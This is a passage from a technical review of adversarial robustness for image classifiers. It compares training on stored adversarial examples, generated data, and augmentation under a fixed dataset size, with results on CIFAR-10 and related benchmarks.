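Wu and colleagues tested stored attacks as baselines for their method. They attacked the CIFAR-10 training pictures with PGD, kept the correct labels, and fine-tuned an ordinary ResNet-18 on the attacked pictures with standard training. They made one dataset by attacking an ordinary network and another by attacking an adversarially trained one. Each was as large as the original training set, so the comparison keeps the training set size fixed. The robust accuracies below are from AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ radius, and the clean accuracy to the right of each is for the same network.

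| Training pictures | Robust accuracy, ε = 2/255 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 4/255 | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.28% | 93.23% | 0.02% | 93.23% |
| Attacks on an ordinary network | 48.21% | 84.66% | 17.86% | 80.48% |
| Attacks on a robust network | 10.51% | 86.06% | 0.21% | 85.83% |

Attacks on the ordinary network raised the new one's robust accuracy at the smaller radius by 42 points and lowered its clean accuracy by less than nine. The method required no attacks during the new network's training. At twice the radius, robust accuracy was less than 18%. The small transformer trained adversarially on the same 50,000 pictures scored about 57% at 8/255, four times the smaller radius. It had a different architecture and was tested with PGD instead of AutoAttack, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

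The other result is that training on data made by attacking a robust network gave almost no protection. This is more surprising, because one might expect a robust network to produce better training material. Wu and colleagues explain it with an illustration of two classes of points in a plane. A robust classifier is a straight line between the classes, well away from both. An attack on this classifier moves the points towards the line, but they stay on the correct side. Standard training on the moved points then produces a new line, which only has to separate those points and may be too close to the original ones in some directions. In the illustration, a fresh attack on the original points defeats the new classifier.

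The linear example suggests a further reason. A robust classifier there puts all its weight on the strong feature, x₁, so the worst attack on it lowers x₁ slightly and leaves the weak, non-robust features unchanged. Standard training on the stored examples then produces much the same fragile classifier as before. An attack on an ordinary classifier does change the weak features, which are the ones the defender wants to spoil. Real networks are not linear, but this would explain why training on attacks against the robust network gave accuracy only four points higher than training on the original data.

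Ilyas and colleagues also started from a robust network, and their dataset did much better against PGD. They used the network differently, rebuilding each picture from the features it relied on. Attacking the network damages those same features.

### Data-centric Robust Learning

Training on stored attacks looks more promising when the attacker cannot see the network. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023) argue that a network can resist transfer attacks without recomputing attacks during training. Their method, Data-centric Robust Learning, generates all its perturbations once, before the robust network begins training. For CIFAR-10, they attack ordinary networks with PGD and store 100,000 attacked images alongside the 50,000 originals. They then train for 30 passes, starting from a network that has already had standard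 training.

Each pass uses 50,000 examples, chosen by how confidently the network classifies them. Let p_c(x) be the probability that the network gives to class c for a clean picture x, and let x′ be the attacked version. The score is

M = ½ [ ( p_y(x) − max over c ≠ y of p_c(x) ) + ( p_y(x′) − max over c ≠ y of p_c(x′) ) ]

Each bracket measures how far the correct class is ahead of its nearest competitor. Suppose the network gives a clean picture of a dog a probability of 0.90 for "dog" and 0.05 for the next class, but gives the attacked version 0.30 for "dog" and 0.60 for "cat". The brackets are 0.85 and −0.30, so M, their average, is 0.275. A picture that the network classifies confidently in both versions might score 0.95. The rule selects the lowest scores first, so it would choose the dog before that picture. All scores start at zero, and the procedure updates them during training.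 In tests with equal numbers of examples per pass, this rule gave higher accuracy than random selection on both clean and attacked pictures.

The method stores 150,000 images, which exceeds the limit of 50,000. Using only 50,000 per pass doesn't fix this, because each pass can draw on the whole collection. The method also departs from standard training by selecting examples based on the network's current confidence. The experiment still shows how much robustness stored perturbations can provide with three times the storage and a modified training procedure.

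To test the method, Yang and colleagues attacked an ordinary ResNet-34 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and gave the resulting images to a much wider network, WideResNet-28-10. Its accuracy under four transfer attacks ranged from 87.06% to 90.16%, compared with 82.69% to 84.11% after PGD adversarial training. With a smaller network, PreActResNet-18, the advantage was about ten percentage points. The method used 150,000 stored images, while adversarial training generated 5 million over 100 passes.

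Two details in the results weaken the case for stored attacks. Yang and colleagues say that their method has higher clean accuracy than adversarial training, but on the larger network it scored 83.83%, against 84.66% for the PGD version. The saving in computation also depends on the kind of adversarial training used for comparison. A fast version, which recomputes attacks with little computation, also generated 150,000 images, so the stored method has no computational advantage over it. With PreActResNet-18, the fast version scored between 80.92% and 82.54% under the transfer attacks, still below the stored method's 87% to 89%.

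### Attackers who know more

The main results assume that the attacker knows only the original dataset. Yang and colleagues also tested attackers who know the network's architecture, the augmented dataset, the training loss or a pair of these. For the WideResNet, knowing the architecture or the loss made no difference, and accuracy stayed above 90%. Knowing the augmented dataset lowered accuracy to 53.12%, and knowing both that dataset and the loss lowered it to 34.69%. This is a serious limitation because the method produces a dataset, and publishing it gives every attacker the information that lowers accuracy most.

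These figures probably overstate the network's robustness. Accuracy was 62.55% against an attacker who knew both the architecture and the dataset, nearly ten points higher than against one who knew only the dataset. Extra knowledge cannot make the best available attack weaker, since an attacker can ignore it, so at least some of the attacks were weaker than they could have been.

Little protection remains under Square Attack, a query attack that requires no knowledge of the weights, the dataset or the loss. The WideResNet's accuracy fell from 58.69% after 100 queries per picture to 1.91% after 2,500, compared with 0.17% for an undefended network. Adding a separate defence that alters the output scores raised the figure to 78.56%, but that defence alone reached 71.76%.

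Yang and colleagues give no result for a full white-box attack, but a white-box attacker can also run Square Attack, so white-box accuracy at the same radius can be no higher than 1.91%. By comparison, Wu, Song and colleagues list an adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 that reaches 67.31% under AutoAttack, though with the help of synthetic data. The stored perturbations made this architecture resistant to attacks built on ordinary networks but gave it almost no protection against attacks aimed at the network itself.

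### Reading the label from the perturbation

In another odd result from Yang and colleagues, their WideResNet classified 83.83% of clean test pictures correctly, but 88.60% of pictures under the PGD transfer attack. A transfer attack that failed completely would leave accuracy unchanged. If both figures cover all 10,000 test pictures, the network must have correctly classified the attacked versions of at least 477 pictures that it had misclassified when clean. Both the WideResNet and the smaller network were more accurate under all four attacks than on clean pictures.

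One possible explanation is label leaking. An attacker usually uses the true label to compute a perturbation meant to move the picture away from that class. The perturbation may contain a pattern that reveals the label, and a network trained on many such perturbations can learn to recognise that pattern. Kurakin and colleagues identified this effect when a network trained on one-step attacks became much more accurate on attacked pictures than on clean ones. They attributed it to the simple, predictable way a one-step attack changes a picture.

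Later work makes it plausible that a network could learn labels from perturbations. *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks* (2022) analyses perturbations mathematically and concludes that a linear classifier can sort them by label, which makes them a perfect shortcut for a network in training. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu (2021) found nearly the same property in perturbations that people add to training data to stop others from learning from it. Yu then made artificial perturbations with this property, and they spoiled training just as effectively, so networks evidently rely on such patterns even when the patterns are too faint to see.

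Yang and colleagues do not test for label leaking in Data-centric Robust Learning, so its presence there is an inference. There is evidence against it, because Kurakin and colleagues found that the effect vanished with iterative attacks, and PGD is iterative. However, the network under attack in their experiments kept changing, whereas the stored perturbations come from fixed networks and reappear in every pass. An unchanging pattern should be easier to learn. The linear example shows the extreme case, in which a classifier trained on one stored attack is almost perfect on attacked examples and almost always wrong on clean ones.

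A comparison within the same experiments offers some support. Among the WideResNets, PGD adversarial training and TRADES both gave lower accuracy on attacked pictures than on clean ones, as expected. The only other method that gave higher accuracy on attacked pictures was ensemble adversarial training, which takes some of its attacks from fixed, already trained networks. Its accuracy rose from 81.10% on clean pictures to 82.56% under the strongest transfer attack. This is weak evidence, because the same method did not produce such a rise with the smaller network.

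The network could also have adapted to attacked pictures without reading labels from them. Two-thirds of the stored images contain perturbations, so clean test pictures may resemble the training data less than attacked ones do. An extended version of the method, with synthetic images, more kinds of attack and an extra loss term, was 95.48% accurate on clean pictures and 93.63% accurate under the PGD attack, so the anomaly does not always occur with stored perturbations.

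Running the attack without the true label would not settle the matter, because *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking on CIFAR-10 even then. A better test would be to add the perturbation computed for a picture of a cat to a picture of a ship. If the network then tended to classify the ship as a cat, it would be getting the label from the perturbation, and an attacker could fool it the same way.

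## The case for more data

Adversarial training updates its attacks as the network learns, but the resulting robustness often fails to carry over to new pictures. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10. Under attack, it classified almost all of its training pictures correctly, but only 47% of the test pictures. Without an attack, its test accuracy was about 87%. They suggested that CIFAR-10 may be too small for training a robust network. If so, fixing the number of examples is the wrong constraint, because robust learning needs more of them than ordinary learning does.

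### One example or many

Schmidt and colleagues proved that such a gap exists in an artificial problem with two classes. Each example has a label y, equally likely to be −1 or +1, and d numbers given by

x = yθ* + σz

Here θ* is the average example of class +1, which the learner does not know, z is random noise with variance 1 in each entry, and σ sets the amount of noise. The length of θ* is √d, so its entries are typically about 1 in size. They proved three results, in which the constants do not depend on d:

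- One example gives a clean accuracy of at least 99%, with high probability, provided that σ is no more than a constant times the fourth root of d.
- Under the same condition, averaging n examples gives a robust accuracy of at least 99% against ℓ∞ attacks of radius ε, for ε up to ¼, once n reaches a constant times ε²√d. For very small ε, below ¼ divided by the fourth root of d, one example is again enough.
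- If σ equals a constant times the fourth root of d and θ* is random, no learning algorithm averages more than about 50% robust accuracy while n is below a constant times ε²√d / log d.

For a fixed radius, the required number of examples therefore grows roughly as the square root of the dimension d, up to an unresolved factor of log d. The lower bound applies to any type of classifier and any amount of computation.

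A numerical example shows where the square root comes from. Suppose d = 160,000, about the number of values in a 231-by-231-pixel colour image. Let every entry of θ* be +1 or −1, with σ = 10 and ε = ¼. A learner with one example multiplies it by its label and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. Each weight is then the correct entry of θ* plus noise about ten times as large. On a new example, each feature contributes 1 towards the correct label on average, because the noise in the weights is independent of the noise in the new example. The total averages 160,000 with a standard deviation of about 40,000, so the classifier is right more than 99.99% of the time.

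An attacker can lower the total by ε times the size of each weight, even when the weight is mostly noise. The weights average about 8 in size, so the attack subtracts 2 per feature and moves the average total from 160,000 to about −160,000. Averaging ten examples reduces the noise in each weight to about 3.2 and the average size of the weights to about 2.6. The attack then subtracts only 0.66 per feature, and robust accuracy rises above 99.99%. In general, n must be large enough to bring εσ/√n below roughly 1, so it grows in proportion to ε²σ². In the model, σ² can grow as √d, and n has to grow with it.

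The lower bound uses a different argument. After seeing n examples, a learner's best estimate of θ* is a scaled-down average of them. If every entry of this estimate is smaller than ε, an attacker can subtract the estimate from examples of class +1 and add it to examples of class −1. As far as the learner can tell, both classes then have mean zero, so no rule does better than guessing. The attacker needs the training data but not the trained classifier.

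This argument is strong only in very high dimensions. With the values of d, σ and ε above, a single example gives an estimate with some entries larger than ¼, so the bound does not prove that every learner needs more than one example. The theorem describes how the number of examples needed grows, but does not estimate how many photographs a real network needs.

The gap also depends on the kind of data. In Schmidt and colleagues' second model, every feature is −1 or +1, so rounding each attacked value to the nearer of the two undoes any attack that changes each value by less than 1. With this step, one example is enough for robust accuracy as well. A similar thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of examples that networks needed on MNIST, whose handwritten digits are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

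### An exponential case

In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) constructed a problem in which the gap is far larger. Each example has d − 1 coordinates that are −1 or +1 at random, and a table assigns a label to every possible combination of them. The last coordinate is the label multiplied by a tiny number δ. A classifier that reads the sign of this coordinate is always right on unmodified examples. A perfectly robust classifier also exists, which ignores the last coordinate and looks up the label in the table.

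An attacker can set the last coordinate to zero with a change of size δ, so a robust learner has to learn the table. The table is random, so knowing one row doesn't help predict any other, and each additional coordinate doubles the number of rows. For a training set of n examples, Prach and Lampert set d to log₂ n, rounded up, plus 7. With the 50,000 examples of CIFAR-10, d would be 23 and the table would have 4,194,304 rows. The training set covers at most 1.2% of them and the learner has to guess the rest, so its average robust accuracy is at most 50.6%.

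In the linear example, deleting the weak features left one strong feature that was easy to learn. The tiny coordinate resembles those weak features, but deleting it leaves a problem that is almost impossible to learn.

The labels of photographs are not random, so Prach and Lampert tested how far CIFAR-10 resembles their construction. They used 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output cannot change by more than the input does. This property lets them prove that no attack within a given radius can change an answer. Certified robust accuracy is the share of pictures whose answer is correct and has such a proof. They trained on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and made more passes over the smaller ones to keep the computation equal. Each doubling of the number of pictures added about five points of certified robust accuracy on the test set at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. More computation on the same pictures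 helped much less. The networks could also reach almost perfect certified robust accuracy on the training set, so a lack of capacity did not limit their test accuracy.

CIFAR-10 also has useful directions of very small magnitude. Prach and Lampert split the pictures into 3,072 principal components, directions ordered by how much the pictures vary along them. Removing the first 512 leaves only about 2% of the variance, but an ordinary network trained on the remainder still classified about 85% of test pictures correctly. A 1-Lipschitz network had a certified robust accuracy of 9%, no better than guessing among ten classes. When they put the 16 strongest components back, the ordinary network reached 86% and the 1-Lipschitz network 35%, compared with 94% and 62% on complete pictures. As in the construction, faint signals are enough for ordinary accuracy but useless for robustness, and the strongest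 signals alone do not generalise well.

### Unlabelled and generated images

If robustness needs more examples, unlabelled pictures are the easiest to collect. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) proved that the additional examples in the Gaussian model do not need labels. A classifier trained on the few labelled examples is accurate enough to label the others, and a second classifier can learn from the enlarged set. They then tested this method on CIFAR-10, adding 500,000 unlabelled pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images. An ordinary network labelled the new pictures, and adversarial training on all 550,000 gave a robust accuracy of 62.5% at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The best comparable method without the new pictures scored 55.4%.

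Carmon and colleagues also used the same enlarged dataset for standard training, which gave 96.4% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. The extra data therefore improved robustness only when the training procedure was also designed to produce it, as the linear example suggests.

Extra pictures improved robustness almost as much without labels as with them. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, adding 531,000 pictures raised robust accuracy at a radius of 4/255 from 75.3% to 86.0% without their labels and to 86.4% with them. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) similarly reports that unlabelled pictures gave over 95% of the improvement from the same number of labelled ones.

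In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) added generated pictures instead of new photographs. They used an existing diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by gradually removing noise, trained only on the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10. An ordinary classifier labelled the generated pictures. Adversarial training with 100 million of them reached a robust accuracy of 66.10%, compared with 57.14% for the same architecture without them.

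Even crude pictures helped a little. Gowal and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to the pixels of each class and drew a million blurry samples from it, which added 0.93 points on a smaller network. Their theoretical explanation is that a network with enough capacity can learn from unrealistic pictures, provided their labels are correct and realistic pictures appear among them often enough. Networks with limited capacity need better pictures. The method helped much less on ImageNet, where robust accuracy at 4/255 rose from 44.44% to 45.30%.

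Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, used a newer diffusion model and reached 70.69% robust accuracy with 50 million generated pictures. They also varied the number of generated pictures while keeping the length of training fixed. Each pass used 50,000 pictures in total, so the networks below differ in the variety of pictures they saw, not the number they processed. The robust accuracies are from AutoAttack at 8/255, for both the best version of the network saved during training and the final one.

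| Generated pictures | Robust accuracy, best version | Robust accuracy, final version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Without generated pictures, the network lost nine points of robust accuracy late in training as it overfitted to the pictures it had. With 500,000 generated pictures, this drop disappeared, and adding more raised robust accuracy by less than two points. Part of this levelling-off is unavoidable, since 400 training passes can use at most 16 million generated pictures. Wang and colleagues attribute the levelling-off to the network's limited capacity, and they used a larger network for their best result.

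The quality of the generated pictures also mattered. Robust accuracy was 57.78% with a million pictures from a generator stopped after 5 steps, and 63.35% with 20 steps, which produced pictures statistically much closer to real ones. That gap is larger than the difference in accuracy between using 100,000 and 1 million good pictures.

Bartoldson and colleagues combined these effects in a scaling law, a formula fitted to many training runs that predicts the loss under attack:

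L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and the other symbols are constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E stays the same. Worse pictures raise both B and E, so a poor generator makes each additional picture less useful and also lowers the best result achievable with any number of pictures.

The formula implies that, with good pictures, the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate. By this standard, Wang and colleagues used too large a network and too few pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network less than a third of the size on more pictures, and it scored 71.59%. Their best network reached 73.71% after training on 500 million samples, 10,000 times as many as CIFAR-10 contains.

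### Larger collections of real images

Other researchers have used real photographs to extend adversarial training to networks with a billion parameters and datasets of more than a billion images (*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, 2024). According to *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, larger language models are not consistently more robust without explicit safety training, but they need fewer examples than smaller ones during adversarial training.

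Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 existing vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They tested each model on random colour changes, two families of semi-transparent geometric masks, objects pasted onto new backgrounds, common corruptions, and artistic renderings such as paintings and embroidery. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of pictures a model classifies correctly before the change but not after. On average, ten times more training data lowered this rate by 3.16 points, while ten times more parameters lowered it by 13.39.

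Larger models usually train on more data, so the figure for each factor includes some of the other's effect. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both together, the effect of data fell to 0.46 points and the effect of model size fell to 12.53. Comparisons within a single architecture suggest that 0.46 is too low. For CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions, increasing one web collection from 400 million to 2.5 billion images lowered the attack success rate from 27.1% to 24.3%. That is a drop of about 3.5 points for each tenfold increase in data.

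The source of the data made a clear difference. A version of DINOv2, which learns without labels, had the lowest attack success rate, 10.3%, after training on 142 million curated images. A SigLIP 2 model of almost the same size nearly matched it, but had trained on 22 billion web images, about 155 times as many. Across all the models, those trained on web-crawled data had attack success rates nearly seven percentage points higher than others trained on the same amount of data. Based on how much the rate fell as training sets grew, making up this difference would take roughly 30 times as many web images.

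Curation can also make a model less robust to some changes. A CLIP model trained on 2 billion carefully filtered images resisted colour changes better than one trained on 2.5 billion images. But under the heaviest circular mask, the attack success rate was 87.7% for the filtered model and 77.3% for the other. Zimmerli and colleagues suspect that the filter removed pictures of partly hidden objects.

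These comparisons are not controlled, because the models differ in architecture and training method as well as in data. The alterations also have no perturbation radius and do not use gradients, so most are closer to common corruptions than to adversarial examples. The 3.16-point figure therefore cannot confirm or refute the theorems about small worst-case perturbations, and it is not comparable with the gains from generated images under AutoAttack.

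### When a designed dataset can replace a larger one

The theorems assume that training examples are drawn independently from the natural distribution. Examples in a designed dataset do not have to be, and the designer may have information that the original examples lack. In the Gaussian model, a designer who knows θ* can store it as a single example labeled +1. The simple learner from the numerical example will then use θ* as its weights and withstand attacks much larger than ¼.

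A designer with ten natural examples and no other knowledge can do almost as well by storing their average as one example. The averaging classifier depends on the data only through this average, so it stays the same. The theorem bounds the number of natural examples that somebody has to observe, which can be much larger than the number that has to be stored.

But the lower bound covers every procedure that turns natural examples into a classifier, including rewriting a dataset and then training on it. A designer who has too few examples and no other source of information therefore cannot get around the bound by editing them. The formal problem of Zhong and colleagues also allows no other source of information, since the transformation starts from the original dataset alone.

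The reply therefore works when the designer brings in information from elsewhere. This information can come from a robust network trained on a larger dataset, or from a person who knows which parts of a picture determine its class. The training set then stays small because someone else has already collected the larger dataset or paid for the expert's time. Attacking a network trained on the same pictures can show the learner which changes to resist, but it provides no new facts about the classes.

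In Prach and Lampert's construction, even complete outside knowledge helps little. A designer who knows the whole table can delete the tiny coordinate, but 50,000 labelled examples can give the learner at most 50,000 of the table's four million rows. The reply holds only if there is a robust rule simple enough to learn from a small number of examples.

For photographs, the results with generated pictures support the data-centric side more than they may seem to, because the generators that Gowal and colleagues and Wang and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 had learned only from its 50,000 training pictures. The rest of their output came from random numbers and from assumptions about images built into their design. Robust accuracy still rose from 57.14% to 70.69% with the same architecture. The original pictures evidently contained much more useful information than adversarial training had extracted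 from them. The suspicion in 2018 that CIFAR-10 was too small to get far beyond 47% was too pessimistic.

Extracting that information took a generator, millions of extra images and adversarial training. When Wang and colleagues added only 50,000 generated images, robust accuracy rose by 1.3 points. However, those images were ordinary samples from the generator, and nobody had optimised them to improve robustness.

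## How a fixed sample count differs from data augmentation

Data augmentation makes extra training inputs by transforming existing ones, for example by mirroring a photograph or adding artificial snow, and the network can still learn from the original. Wang and colleagues also kept the originals when they added 50,000 generated images to the 50,000 in CIFAR-10. With a fixed sample count, a snowy picture has to replace another picture. Zhong and colleagues distinguish their method from augmentation on these grounds. They split the original pictures at random into three groups, leave the first unchanged, attack every picture in the second and corrupt every picture in the third. If a picture gets snow, the training set no longer contains its original version.

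### Sixteen conditions in 50,000 pictures

Suppose a network must classify pictures in 16 conditions: clean, adversarial and 14 kinds of corruption. Full augmentation of a 50,000-picture set stores every picture in every condition, for a total of 800,000. If the set must stay at 50,000 pictures, an equal split gives each condition 3,125. With ten classes, the network then has about 312 foggy pictures of frogs to learn from, instead of 5,000. If half the set is adversarial, each of the other 15 conditions gets only about 1,667 pictures.

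The fixed set still contains all 50,000 original pictures, but only one of the 16 versions of each. How much this hurts depends on how well the network can apply what it learns about fog on ships and trucks to frogs. Zhong and colleagues list this as a limitation of their approach, because a dataset that cannot grow has trouble holding enough information about both clean and perturbed pictures.

### Stored examples, distinct inputs and gradient steps

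Comparisons between datasets often confuse the number of stored examples, the number of distinct inputs the network sees during training, and the number of gradient steps (weight updates).

With 50,000 pictures and batches of 125, one pass through the data takes 400 steps. A run of 100 passes takes 40,000 steps and shows the network 5 million inputs, many of which may be repeats. The table compares four methods trained for this long.

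| Method | Stored examples | Distinct inputs (at most) | Passes | Gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rewritten dataset | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100 | 40,000 |
| Stored augmentation, 16 versions of each picture | 800,000 | 800,000 | 6.25 | 40,000 |
| On-the-fly augmentation | 50,000 | 5 million | 100 | 40,000 |
| Adversarial training | 50,000 | 5 million | 100 | 40,000 |

On-the-fly augmentation alters each picture at random when the training program loads it, and discards the result after use. The number of distinct inputs this produces depends on the transformation. Adding random noise produces a new input every time. A common recipe for CIFAR-10 mirrors half the pictures at random and shifts each one by up to four pixels in each direction. This allows 81 positions and two orientations, or 162 versions of a picture, and the network would see about 75 different ones in 100 passes.

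Adversarial training has the same entries in the table as on-the-fly augmentation, but its alterations depend on the network's current weights and take much more computation. *From Snow to Rain* (2026), a comparison of robust training methods, groups some kinds of augmentation with standard training because they add a fixed amount of computation per batch. Adversarial training needs more computation as the number of attack iterations rises, so two runs with the same number of gradient steps can require different amounts of computation.

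Training for 100 passes over the fixed set takes as many gradient steps as 6.25 passes over the augmented set. In both runs, the network sees 312,500 foggy pictures, counting repeats. The fixed set contains 3,125 different foggy pictures, each shown 100 times, while the augmented set contains 50,000, each shown about six times.

If an experimenter instead trained for 100 passes on each set, training on the larger set would take 640,000 steps, 16 times as many as on the smaller one. If the network trained on the larger set turned out more robust, the experimenter could not tell whether the added pictures or the longer training was responsible.

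### When longer training looks like better data

Pellegrini, Pandolfini and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors*, give an example of this confusion and a way to avoid it. They trained four kinds of network to recognise AI-generated images and tested them on images from generators newer than any in the training set. The test images also had distortions like those that social media sites introduce. They scored each detector by AUROC, the probability that it rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real image.

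For the same number of gradient steps, using more altered copies of each training image raised the average score by at most 0.04 percentage points compared with repeating passes over four copies. One pass over four copies gave 90.11%. Doubling the number of copies to eight raised the score to 92.56%, and a second pass over the original four raised it to 92.55%. Twelve copies and one pass gave 93.35%, compared with 93.31% for four copies and three passes. Sixteen copies and one pass gave 93.74%, compared with 93.72% for four copies and four passes.

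The AI-GenBench benchmark allows at most four copies per image to keep comparisons fair, but it does not limit the number of training passes. An entrant can get the same improvement as from extra copies by training longer, so the rule does little to make results comparable.

### The exchange rate between augmentation and new pictures

Variety matters more when a network sees the same pictures many times. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, measured its value in additional real pictures. They used CINIC-10, a larger collection in the style of CIFAR-10, and trained every ResNet-18 network for 60,000 steps, whatever the size of its dataset. They first trained networks without augmentation on sets of 1,000 to 192,000 pictures and fitted a curve to their accuracy:

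f(x) = a·x⁻ᶜ + b

Here x is the number of pictures and a, b and c are fitted constants. If f_ref is this curve and f_aug is the corresponding curve with augmentation, then augmenting x pictures is worth

f_ref⁻¹( f_aug(x) ) − x

additional real ones. The inverse function f_ref⁻¹ gives the number of unaugmented pictures needed to reach a certain accuracy. Dividing that number by x gives an exchange rate. If 48,000 augmented pictures train a network as well as 96,000 ordinary ones, the rate is 2.

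Geiping and colleagues also replaced each of 48,000 pictures with a fixed number of stored views. With one view per picture, the dataset stays the same size, as a fixed sample budget requires. The rates below are for accuracy on ordinary test pictures. TrivialAugment applies one change to colour or geometry, drawn at random from a list of 14.

| Transformation | One view | Two views | Eight views | Fresh view in every pass |
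|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror image (two views: original and mirror image) | 0.96 | 1.89 | – | – |
| Upside-down image (two views: original and upside-down image) | 0.05 | 1.30 | – | – |
| Random flips and crops | 0.99 | 1.93 | 3.72 | 3.79 |
| TrivialAugment | 0.72 | 0.96 | 1.50 | 2.12 |
| TrivialAugment with flips and crops | 0.70 | 1.31 | 2.86 | about 4 |

The upside-down pictures show the difference between replacement and addition most clearly. When 48,000 of them replaced the originals, they were worth only about 2,400 ordinary pictures. Adding them to the originals instead improved the dataset, making it worth about 62,400 ordinary pictures.

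No transformation that Geiping and colleagues tried had a rate above 1 with a single view, so replacing every picture never improved this network's accuracy on ordinary test pictures. Rates rose quickly with the second view, and for flips and crops, eight stored views were almost as good as unlimited fresh ones. Because every run had the same number of steps, longer training cannot explain these gains. Running some experiments four times as long changed the results only slightly. For example, the rate for random crops with fresh views rose from 2.59 to 2.74.

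This seems to conflict with the deepfake results, where extra copies helped hardly more than extra passes. The difference is probably due to repetition. With one view per picture, Geiping and colleagues' networks trained on each stored image 160 times and could easily memorise it. With eight views, they trained on each one 20 times. The deepfake detectors trained on each copy at most four times, so there was little memorisation for more variety to prevent. Networks usually make many passes over a rewritten CIFAR-10, so the exchange rates are the better guide for it.

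Even at an exchange rate of 2, a stored copy may contain less information than a new photograph. *RoboAug* (2026), which augments recordings of robots, points out that altered copies share content and labels with their sources. Standard guarantees about learning depend on the number of independent examples, which is therefore smaller than the total. For instance, the 800,000 pictures in the earlier example come from only 50,000 scenes.

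### Replacement under corruption

Replacing each training picture with one TrivialAugment view was like losing 28% of the data when the networks were tested on ordinary pictures, but it helped on corrupted ones. Geiping and colleagues tested their networks on CIFAR-10-C, the version of CIFAR-10 with common corruptions, and found that the replacement raised accuracy above the highest level that the fitted curve predicts for any number of unaltered pictures.

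This conclusion has two weaknesses. The curve is based on sets of at most 192,000 pictures, so the claim about any number of pictures is an extrapolation. Some of the training transformations also resemble the test corruptions. Blurring every training picture was enough to exceed the curve's limit, but CIFAR-10-C contains blurred pictures, and Hendrycks and Dietterich's rule for that benchmark discourages this kind of training. Unrelated transformations can even reduce robustness. Training on 48,000 pictures with fresh random flips and crops gave about the same result on the corrupted test as training on only 12,000 ordinary pictures.

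*Augmentron* (Tandon, Doriwala and colleagues, November 2026) tests replacement without this overlap in robotics. It started with 1,793 recorded demonstrations of three tasks, including folding a towel, and replaced half of them with versions that had computer-generated surroundings or work surfaces. Each original demonstration appeared once, either as recorded or altered, and training on each dataset took 30,000 steps. The success rate rose from 18.0% to 45.3% with unfamiliar objects on the table, and from 50.7% to 67.3% on a shiny steel surface.

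Success in the original setting also rose, from 66.7% to 76.7%, although it fell from 86% to 72% on the task of placing a cup on a saucer. Each overall figure comes from 150 physical trials, but only one model was trained per task and dataset, so chance differences between training runs could account for some of the gain. The new scenery came from an image generator trained on other data, so the designers added outside information without adding demonstrations.

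Tandon and colleagues also tried keeping all the original demonstrations and adding two altered versions of each, which tripled the size of the dataset. After 30,000 steps, the success rate with unfamiliar objects was 50.7%, higher than with replacement, but the rates in the original setting and on the steel surface were lower. They warn against drawing strong conclusions from this comparison, because the run on the larger dataset followed a schedule designed for 45,000 steps.

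### Why several views help

Fort, Brock and colleagues (2021), in *Drawing Multiple Augmentation Samples Per Image During Training Efficiently Decreases Test Error*, separated two effects of random alterations. Let F(x, ξ) be picture x after an alteration with random settings ξ. Augmentation changes the loss that training minimises from ℓ(x) to its average over all settings, E[ℓ(F(x, ξ))]. Ordinary on-the-fly augmentation estimates this average from a single random draw each time, which adds noise to the gradient. Fort and colleagues used n draws for each picture in a batch:

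(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ( F(x, ξᵢ) )

Using more augmentation draws leaves the average loss unchanged but reduces the noise. On CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, accuracy was 61.4% without augmentation, 74.1% with one draw and 74.3% with 16. So nearly all of the benefit came from the change in the average loss, and the noise slightly reduced accuracy.

In that experiment, batch size and computation per step grew with the number of draws. In another experiment, Fort and colleagues kept the batch size at 1,024 and the number of updates at 400,000, so every run computed the same number of gradients. Four draws per picture gave 73.7% accuracy, compared with 72.1% for one draw, even though each batch contained only a quarter as many different original pictures.

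Their work also shows why the number of passes through the data is a poor measure of training. Their best ImageNet network made only 34 passes, but each pass included 16 altered copies of every picture, so the network processed more than 500 altered copies of each original.

A fixed rewritten dataset makes one draw per picture and keeps it. Its training loss is

(1/N) Σⱼ ℓ( F(xⱼ, ξⱼ) )

where N is the number of pictures and each ξⱼ stays the same throughout training. For weights chosen without looking at these draws, the expected value of this loss is exactly the augmented loss. But training fits the weights to the draws, and the same ones come back in every pass. The network can therefore learn the details of one foggy picture without learning to ignore fog.

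Geiping and colleagues attribute more of the benefit to randomness. They measured flatness, which is how far a trained network's weights can move in a random direction before its loss reaches a set level. Researchers associate flatness with better performance on new pictures. The flatness score was 11.4 without augmentation. For TrivialAugment with flips and crops, it was 16.3 with four fixed views and 20.1 with fresh views. But fresh views also provide more distinct inputs, so the higher score may not be due to the randomness itself.

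### AugMix and similar methods

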